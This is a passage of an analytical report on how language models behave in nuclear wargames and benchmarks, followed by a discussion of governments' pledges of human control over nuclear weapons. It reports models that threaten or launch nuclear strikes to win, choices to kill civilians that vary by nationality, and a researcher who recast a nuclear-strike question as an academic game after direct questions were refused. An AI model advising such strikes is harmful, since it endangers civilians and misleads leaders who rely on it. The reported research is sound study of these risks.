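Claude's forecasts of its opponents' actions were wrong by an average of 85 points on Payne's scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These averages are hard to interpret because the scale's rungs are unevenly spaced. An error of 85 points is roughly the difference between a diplomatic protest and deep strikes into enemy territory, but near the top it is smaller than the gap between two adjacent rungs. The frequency of large underestimates is more informative. Between 6 and 11 per cent of each model's forecasts were at least 200 points too low.

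Some of these mistakes came at critical moments. Near the end of a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to outright victory. It treated GPT-5.2's earlier empty threats as a sign of weakening resolve and predicted a nuclear demonstration at most. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won. Jervis described how human leaders also fit new evidence to what they already believe.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, and Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. Comparing that figure with how often opponents de-escalated after conventional actions would show whether nuclear threats made de-escalation more or less likely. Many of the nuclear-level actions were also attempts to make an opponent retreat from a conflict already under way, which is compellence, so they provide little evidence about whether nuclear weapons keep states from starting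 wars.

The rules also left out much of what makes deterrence work. A strike that gave one side a winning lead ended the game, so the loser could not retaliate. Mutual destruction happened only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A second-strike capability was therefore worth much less in the game than it is to a real state.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used separate questions instead of a game. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 are about escalation, and the rest are about arms control, preventing other states from getting nuclear weapons, or a state's decision whether to build its own. Changing the country and adding sentences to the scenarios produced 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

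The escalation questions offered five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Claude never chose to use nuclear force. Gemini chose it most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

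When a model answered the same escalation question five times, its answers often differed. All five agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions, and for 24 per cent the model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. An officer who asks once has a 20 per cent chance of seeing that advice, while one who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Asking repeatedly can show the officer that the model's advice is unstable.

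Answers also depended on which country the model was advising. The average nuclear-option rate was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of these differences may reflect real policy. Pakistan threatens to use nuclear weapons early to deter a conventional attack, and in a small sample of answers about China, a quarter mentioned the country's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues decline to call the differences bias because they have no neutral standard to compare them with.

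A model's restraint in one area did not carry over to others. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the seven other models. A government that chose a model for its caution in wargames could find its advice on a treaty less cooperative than expected.

The fixed options also affected the models' answers. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 19 per cent of their answers to questions about escalation. Across all four subjects, the models wrote 40 alternatives, only one of which contained a nuclear element. Many combined or qualified the listed options, for example by backing diplomacy with pressure.

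### The nuclear taboo in models

The nuclear taboo is supposed to restrain leaders even when they do not fear retaliation, so the best test uses an opponent that cannot retaliate. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a test in which a model advised a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a contest with a state that had no nuclear weapons. A launch would win at once and without risk. Touchent told the model that the state's leaders expected to win, but did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike.

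Touchent tested nine models 30 times in each of four languages and three situations. Five of them, including GPT-5.2, launched nuclear weapons in most runs whatever the language, even when their side was certain to win without launching. The other four launched less often. In English, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs when its side was losing and never otherwise.

Language made a large difference for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese when its side was already winning. When the sides were level, the figures were 93 and 17 per cent. The gap was much smaller when only a launch could prevent defeat, at 97 and 90 per cent.

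A further test suggested that the language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. When its side was already winning and the question was in English, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs if told to reason in English and 37 per cent if told to reason in Japanese. Adding the instruction to reason in English had raised the rate from 40 to 93 per cent, although the instruction did not mention war or ethics.

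Touchent suggests that Japanese writing reflects the memory of the atomic bombings. For example, Japanese, unlike English, has a prefix for people and things exposed to the bomb. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because French also reduced Sonnet's launches to zero when its side was winning, yet raised the launch rate of another model, Gemini Pro 3.1, from 53 to 100 per cent. No model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

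Sonnet launched less often when its reasoning contained moral words. In the English runs where its side was winning, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs with moral words and 11 of the 17 without them. The model produced its reasoning and its decision together, so this does not prove that moral reasoning prevented launches.

In Payne's games, Claude and Gemini discussed nuclear weapons mainly as tools for getting results. GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets but never expressed horror at using them. Payne says the models did seem to treat all-out war as a special threshold, much higher than the one set by the human taboo against any nuclear use. He suggests that they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis. He also says the human taboo may be weaker than it looks, because the great powers have never faced a crisis severe enough to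 break it.

Jensen and colleagues consider their models' low rate of nuclear use consistent with the nuclear taboo. It could also reflect prudence, since the models always had non-nuclear alternatives and the scenarios, unlike Touchent's, did not remove the risk of retaliation.

### Why the results differ so much

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, with very different results.

| | *AI Arms and Influence* | Jensen and colleagues | Touchent |
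|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | About 16 turns in an average game | One | One, after nine scripted rounds |
| Goal | Gain territory from a nuclear-armed rival | Recommend a course of action | Win against a rival without nuclear weapons |
| Options | 30 | 5 | 11 |
| Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 | 64% of games | Under 2% of escalation answers | 93–100% of runs |

Part of the gap arises because Payne's figures are shares of games, while the benchmark's are shares of answers. A model with a constant 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. Payne's three models made 658 choices in total. By one count in his paper, they chose nuclear use or something more severe 28 times before a game's final turn, and could have done so at most 42 more times on final turns. That is between 4 and 11 per cent of their choices, still higher than in the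 benchmark but much closer to it.

Repeated play can also change what a model chooses. A side that has lost ground for ten turns faces a different decision from one in its first crisis, and an opponent's nuclear threat may make the model's own threats seem normal. The benchmark cannot measure these effects because it presents each question separately.

Winning conditions probably explain much of the rest. Payne's rules rewarded the more escalatory side, and Touchent made a launch the surest way to win. A model that launches under those rules may simply be playing the game well. The benchmark had no score, so its models could recommend restraint without being penalized.

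The option lists also matter because they divided nuclear use differently. Payne's list let a model move from a nuclear demonstration to a strike on one military target, then to several strikes. The benchmark had a single option for any use of nuclear weapons, which covered both a small strike at sea and the destruction of a city. Nuclear options made up a smaller share of Payne's list (a third) than of the benchmark's (two-fifths).

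Some of Payne's scenarios also encouraged nuclear use. According to one, success required "decisive nuclear action". According to another, the nuclear taboo existed for good reason but all options must be considered. In the benchmark, sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the nuclear-option rate for only three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Wording is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although its effect could build up over many turns.

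Human wargames have the same problem. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, says that the amount of nuclear use depends on what the organisers want to test. For example, a game about restoring peace after a nuclear strike has to include one. Chris McGuire, another former official, says in the same discussion that recent studies have shown AI to be much more ready than people to use nuclear weapons. The three studies in the table cannot establish that, because none of them included human players. *Human vs. Machine* included human players but no nuclear options.

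League and Dawson (2026) ran their own AI wargame between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they argue that nobody yet knows why models escalate in such games. Researchers could find out by running Payne's game with the same model and changing one feature at a time, for example by removing the reward for escalation or letting a defeated side retaliate before the game ends. Comparing the results with those of human players in the same versions would show which effects are specific to models.

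### What the tests show about advice to leaders

None of these studies gave a leader a model's advice. In the experiment that simulated a position like Petrov's, people who had come to trust an AI were more likely to launch when it recommended a strike, so a model's tendencies could influence decisions even if it had no authority to make them. The benchmark most resembles how an official might ask for advice, since planners give leaders short lists of options. But officials could ask follow-up questions, and a military system would have its own instructions and secret documents that might change its answers.

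Jensen and colleagues worry that models which offer nuclear threats so readily could help make such threats seem normal. Scale AI, which developed NDM Bench with CSIS, states in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

GPT-5.2's change under deadlines may be Payne's most useful result for a government. Officials who tested that model only in open-ended exercises would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious, and might have been badly surprised by its advice during an ultimatum. They could avoid this by testing with deadlines. Touchent's results are a reason to test in several languages too, since allies using the same model in English and Japanese could receive opposite advice about the same crisis.

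Both sets of results describe particular models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer ones since Payne's tournament. Two of his three models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, were not their makers' most powerful. Other researchers have tested some later versions. Touchent's nine models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Pro 3.1, which was also tested in the benchmark. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) made the kind of comparison with humans that nuclear studies need. It gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the same background reading and options as human students in four simulations, one of which was about tensions between the United States and China.

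Newer models have had only informal tests. In November, Fitoussi asked several models whether they would destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians on their own side if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians (*I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, 2026). Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, in 21 when they came from a fictional country, and in 27 when they were Chinese. The more powerful Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

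Fitoussi's results suggest that nationality can still affect a recent model's choices, and that two models from the same company and generation can differ sharply. The question involved no nuclear weapons, so the results cannot show whether newer models would use them less. No published study seems to have repeated Payne's tournament with the newest models, though Payne wrote in February that some follow-up work had begun.

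### Mapping the possible paths of a crisis

Even a model that gives poor advice could help people think of things they had missed. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that policymakers should use AI to explore the many ways a crisis could develop, rather than ask whether it can predict nuclear war.

Keay gave a model military doctrine, historical cases and findings from wargames, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. He then ran hundreds of simulations, including a 2030 war between the United States and China over Taiwan and a 2035 war that also involved Russia. Nuclear use tended to occur when one side was about to lose the conventional war in a region, even though its survival as a state was not at stake. That use was usually limited, and most of the wars ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

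If Keay is right, a government that expects its rival to use nuclear weapons only to save itself from destruction could misjudge when that rival is likely to use them. He reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players and sees this as support for the simulations. The support is weaker than it looks, because the model had already received findings from wargames. Even with many simulations, a result such as 30 per cent ending in nuclear use would describe the model's behaviour under those instructions, and the chance of nuclear use in a real war could be very different.

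However, mapping does not require such percentages to be right. Even one simulation can be useful if it reveals a plausible path to war that planners had overlooked, because they can then examine that path themselves. By simulating many versions of a crisis, they might also find that losing a certain radar makes escalation more likely, and then ask human experts whether the reason makes sense. Exercises with senior officials are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times.

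Language models may be weakest at judging politics. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested them on the early stages of that year's Middle East conflict, using only the information available at each point. They were generally more reliable about economics and logistics than about politically ambiguous situations with several actors. They also predicted at first that the conflict would be contained quickly, and only later described wider escalation and exhaustion. Models used early in a nuclear crisis to map how it might unfold could miss dangerous paths for the same reason.

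Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no wargame using language models should inform military planning or policy without a safety case, which is a documented, auditable argument that the system is safe for that purpose. He would instead use such games to find faults in the models. He worries, among other things, that a model that decides the results of each move can itself cause escalation. GPT-3.5 decided the results in the game by Rivera and colleagues, while Payne used fixed rules to decide who gained territory.

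Matlin also worries about a failure of strategic imagination, which would defeat the purpose of mapping. Planners could reduce this risk by running the same crisis on several models and having experts on the countries involved review the results. The experts would have to be careful about rejecting paths that seem implausible, because they may have failed to imagine them.

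## Human control as a promise between rivals

Governments have responded to worries about AI and nuclear weapons mainly by promising to keep humans in control. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made or endorsed such a promise. Their rivals have reason to doubt these promises, because "human control" has no agreed meaning and no government can inspect another's command system.

### What human control means

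The usual terms for human control come from conventional weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (July 2026) cites a 2012 US Defense Department definition. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon can attack only targets that a human operator has selected and authorised. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but it can attack without approval. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that governments have done little to clarify what they mean by these terms or by "meaningful human control".

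These definitions cover what a person can do but not what that person knows. Human control of nuclear weapons can mean authorisation, a veto or informed refusal. Authorisation means nothing launches unless a person orders it after seeing evidence of that particular attack. A veto means the weapons will launch unless a person stops them. Informed refusal means the person who authorises a launch also understands the evidence well enough to recognise and reject a bad recommendation.

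Requiring the order to come after the evidence rules out the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed. A president who had chosen responses months earlier and then switched the system on could claim that a human had decided, even though nobody had judged whether the attack was real.

Requiring a leader's authorisation to launch and allowing only a veto have opposite results when the leader cannot be reached. In a false alarm, a system that needs authorisation does nothing, while one that launches unless vetoed starts a nuclear war. In a real attack, the veto system retaliates and the authorisation system does not, unless someone else has authority to give the order.

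Exercises could measure informed refusal by mixing good and bad recommendations and comparing how often a leader rejects each. A leader who rejected 60 per cent of the bad ones and 5 per cent of the good ones would be adding a lot of judgement, but he would be adding none if he rejected 5 per cent of both, even though he signed every order.

### A leader with six minutes

Suppose a leader has six minutes to decide. An AI-written summary puts the chance of a missile attack at 95 per cent, and the only recommended option is to launch his silo-based missiles before the enemy destroys them.

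He clearly has the power to authorise, since nothing will launch without his order. It is much less clear that he can make an informed decision to refuse. He can't tell from the summary whether the satellites and radars agree or whether one faulty feed produced the whole picture, and his advisers have read the same summary. If he rejects the only option, he has to think of another himself. Waiting for the alarm to be resolved may not work either. Barrett and colleagues' central estimate is that about 18 per cent of false alarms would still be unresolved after six minutes.

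A leader could refuse simply because he does not know enough, but refusing is much easier if he has submarines at sea than if he could lose all his weapons by waiting. His ability to refuse therefore depends on his forces as well as his software.

A leader who uses AI to assess an alarm would be helped by sensor readings that the AI has not processed, the strongest argument that the alarm is false, an option to wait, and an officer who has examined the evidence separately. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative says that without safeguards like these, it is unclear what meaningful human control would consist of when leaders rely on AI assessments.

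### Who has promised what

The Arms Control Association has collected most of the official statements:

| State | Date | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| United States, United Kingdom, France | August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
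| United States | October 2022 | The Nuclear Posture Review promises a human "in the loop" for the same actions |
| Pakistan | September 2024 | Endorsed a summit text with the August 2022 wording; separately called human control of nuclear-use decisions "a principle Pakistan supports" |
| United States, China | November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
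| United States | December 2024 | Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 says AI "should not compromise" the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions |
| China | November 2025 | It is essential that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" |
| India | February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
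| Russia | May 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" (unofficial translation) |
| United States | May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions |

Israel and North Korea have made no such pledge. Israel could hardly make one without acknowledging that it has nuclear weapons.

China was initially reluctant to make a formal commitment. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that Beijing had signalled at the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had avoided direct official statements. At the Seoul summit on military AI in September 2024, nearly 60 countries endorsed the text that Pakistan supported, but China declined, according to Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*. Xi made his joint statement with Biden two months later.

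The American law is weaker than it sounds. *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won’t Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons* describes a 2023 bill that would have made the Pentagon's policy law. Section 1638 instead states what AI "should not" do. ETO AGORA's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* lists the section's heading as a "Sense of Congress", which Congress uses to express opinions without creating enforceable duties.

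### What the pledges leave out

The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and India's is about equally narrow. Software could detect the attack, estimate its size, write the summary and choose which options to present without breaking either promise, as long as a person made the final decision. If the software picked three options out of ten, it would have rejected seven before the leader saw anything.

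The wording that the United States, Britain and France adopted in 2022 goes further, because it covers "informing" a decision as well as executing it. Read strictly, it would require a person at every important step of warning and advice. But if an analyst forwarded a machine's summary without checking it, that would arguably count as human involvement. An early draft of the Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023, had similar wording. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) points out that the published version leaves it out.

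Section 1638 mainly protects what happens after the president has decided. According to the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, it also says that AI should not compromise how forces validate messages from their commanders. That would help against a forged launch order but not a mistaken warning. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section allows AI in early warning.

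American nuclear commanders already use AI outside the launch decision. Kimball reports that Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission because they help to interpret large amounts of data. His statement shows that the United States considers extensive use of AI compatible with its pledge. Correll did not say which data he meant, so the statement does not establish that AI helps to judge whether an attack is under way.

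### The votes at the United Nations

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on human control for the first time in a resolution about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of these systems as a whole, including communications. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that implement human control and rule out systems that initiate nuclear use autonomously.

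The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine countries that voted against it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) says that all the nuclear weapons states opposed it or abstained, which would put China, India and Pakistan among the countries that abstained.

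Four of the six nuclear-armed states that voted no had already promised human control or would do so within months. Their votes did not necessarily contradict that promise, because the resolution covered much more than launch and asked for public policies on a very secret subject. But the vote suggests that they would rather define human control themselves than let other states do it.

The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives similar evidence. According to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go*, the second revised draft called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control", and the third removed this. InDepthNews reports that Russia alone had opposed the earlier language on AI in nuclear command. Yet in its national report to the conference, Russia said that human judgement was decisive in its own nuclear forces. It had explained part of its position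 in 2024, when it objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. The complaint about wording is fair, but it could also serve a state that wanted to avoid any precise obligation.

The NPT review conference failed to agree on a final document, but a major reason was a dispute over language criticising Iran, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. Its failure is therefore poor evidence that governments reject human control. Human control has wide support among states without nuclear weapons, and on 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for it. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted that conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

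### How much a rival should believe

In Jervis's terms, a pledge of human control is a signal, which honest and dishonest governments can both send. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival has secretly automated retaliation. It expects nine in ten states without automation to make the pledge, and eight in ten states with automation to make it too, because lying has few consequences. By Bayes' rule, the pledge lowers its estimate only to 4.5 per cent. If the consequences were serious enough that only two in ten would lie, the estimate would fall to 1.2 per cent.

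An honest government gives up little by pledging human control, since most leaders do not want to hand over the decision anyway. Perry World House says that governments have found automated launch relatively easy to disavow, though they have not formally renounced it. A domestic ban on funding automated launch would be more convincing, because engineers and auditors would know that such work was illegal, and some might expose it.

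Verification is the harder problem, because inspectors could confirm that a launch console has a switch for a human but could not rule out software that bypasses it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin accepts that agreements to restrict AI would be difficult to verify and recommends that states also limit their own use of it. These limits can reduce the danger even if no rival believes they are being kept.

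A rival can get better evidence from how a state keeps its weapons than from what its government promises. If the warheads are in storage, no software can launch them. China and India have typically kept most of theirs that way. If China puts more warheads on missiles in silos, other governments will have to rely more on its promises.

Even a pledge that rivals fully believed might do little to reduce the fear of accidental war. Suppose a government puts the chance of a mistaken launch by its rival at 1 per cent a year, with 0.1 per cent from automated launch and 0.9 per cent from people acting on false warnings. The pledge would remove only the 0.1 per cent. It could also do harm in a crisis, because a government convinced that a human orders every launch would find it harder to believe that a stray missile was an accident.

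The United States gave up very little bargaining leverage by making the pledge, because human control was already American policy. China gave up some ambiguity. Both countries remained free to use AI in warning, planning and targeting, and a rival would probably concede more to restrict those uses. A paper from the John Quincy Adams Society (2025) treats the pledge as a modest starting point for wider arms control talks. So far it has not led to any on this subject. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear-armed states are not discussing how to put human control into practice.

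### Proposals for making the promise more convincing

Williams recommends fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic checks of nuclear systems for anything that could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Reviewers could, for example, plant an error in an AI-written summary and see whether anyone caught it. The findings would mostly stay secret, so a rival would learn little about particular weaknesses. But the rival might readily believe that the state had tried to fix them, because no government wants to start a nuclear war by mistake.

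In technical talks, states could settle what the promise means, including whether a leader who switches on an automatic system in advance still counts as in control. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of experts on how they use AI in nuclear command. Perry World House thinks agreements are more feasible than many people assume. Much of the relevant technology comes from private companies, so some of its standards and testing practices are already public, and armed forces adopt it slowly enough that an agreement would not be out of date within months. Even after talks, a rival would still be unsure whether a state was keeping its word.

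Kimball's version of automated firebreaks would physically disconnect warning algorithms from launch systems. He would also bar AI from selecting targets for nuclear war plans or for new strikes during a war. Unlike most official pledges, his proposal would therefore restrict AI's influence on a leader's options. A rival could not see either restriction from outside, but if a state let inspectors in, it could show them physical separation more easily than software limits.

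Crisis communication links could change beliefs when it matters most. *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) lists one such link, CATALINK, among the Institute for Security and Technology's projects. It is meant to be a resilient global system. CATALINK could prove that a message was genuine but not that it was true, so a leader explaining a stray drone would still be more convincing if he also grounded similar aircraft.

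A binding ban on automated launch would be as hard to verify as a pledge, but states would have more reason not to break it. A state caught cheating would have violated a treaty, and some of its own officials might refuse to take part. Such a ban looks unlikely. In November 2026, UN talks on autonomous weapons left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, after opposition from large arms producers including the United States and Russia, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A ban limited to nuclear launch would restrict them less, since both already say that humans make that decision.

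Giving leaders more time would probably help the most. Kimball also wants states to stop relying on prompt retaliation. This could give the leader described above hours instead of six minutes to decide, enough time to question the summary and ask for other options. Rivals could also observe some of the changes, such as removing warheads from missiles, though states that rely on silos would be harder to persuade.

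### Why a state that fears decapitation might refuse

A state may rationally object to promising human control if it fears decapitation, an attack that kills its leaders or cuts them off before they can order retaliation. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear policy provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, though it does not specify whether a machine or an officer would launch it.

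Suppose such a state puts the chance of a decapitating attack at 3 per cent a year, and believes that automated retaliation would cut this to 1 per cent by deterring most attackers. If the automated system had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of launching by mistake, the combined risk would fall from 3 to 1.5 per cent, and automation would look sensible. If the chance of a mistake were 3 per cent, the combined risk would rise to 4 per cent. A state with secure submarines might face only a 0.1 per cent chance of such an attack, so even a system with a 0.5 per cent chance of error would make it less safe. A promise of human control is therefore easiest to get from states like this one, which have the least reason to automate.

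The objection is weaker against a promise that some human, not necessarily the head of state, will authorise every launch. A threatened government could give officers in several places authority to retaliate if the leadership died. That would meet the definition of authorisation, because a person would still have to see evidence of the attack and give the order. But a dictator who fears a coup may not trust officers with that authority.

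Rivals could make the promise of human control more attractive by reducing the fear of decapitation. The United States, for instance, could say that it would not target North Korea's leaders at the start of a war. But Pyongyang could not verify that either, and American aircraft and missiles nearby could still strike them.
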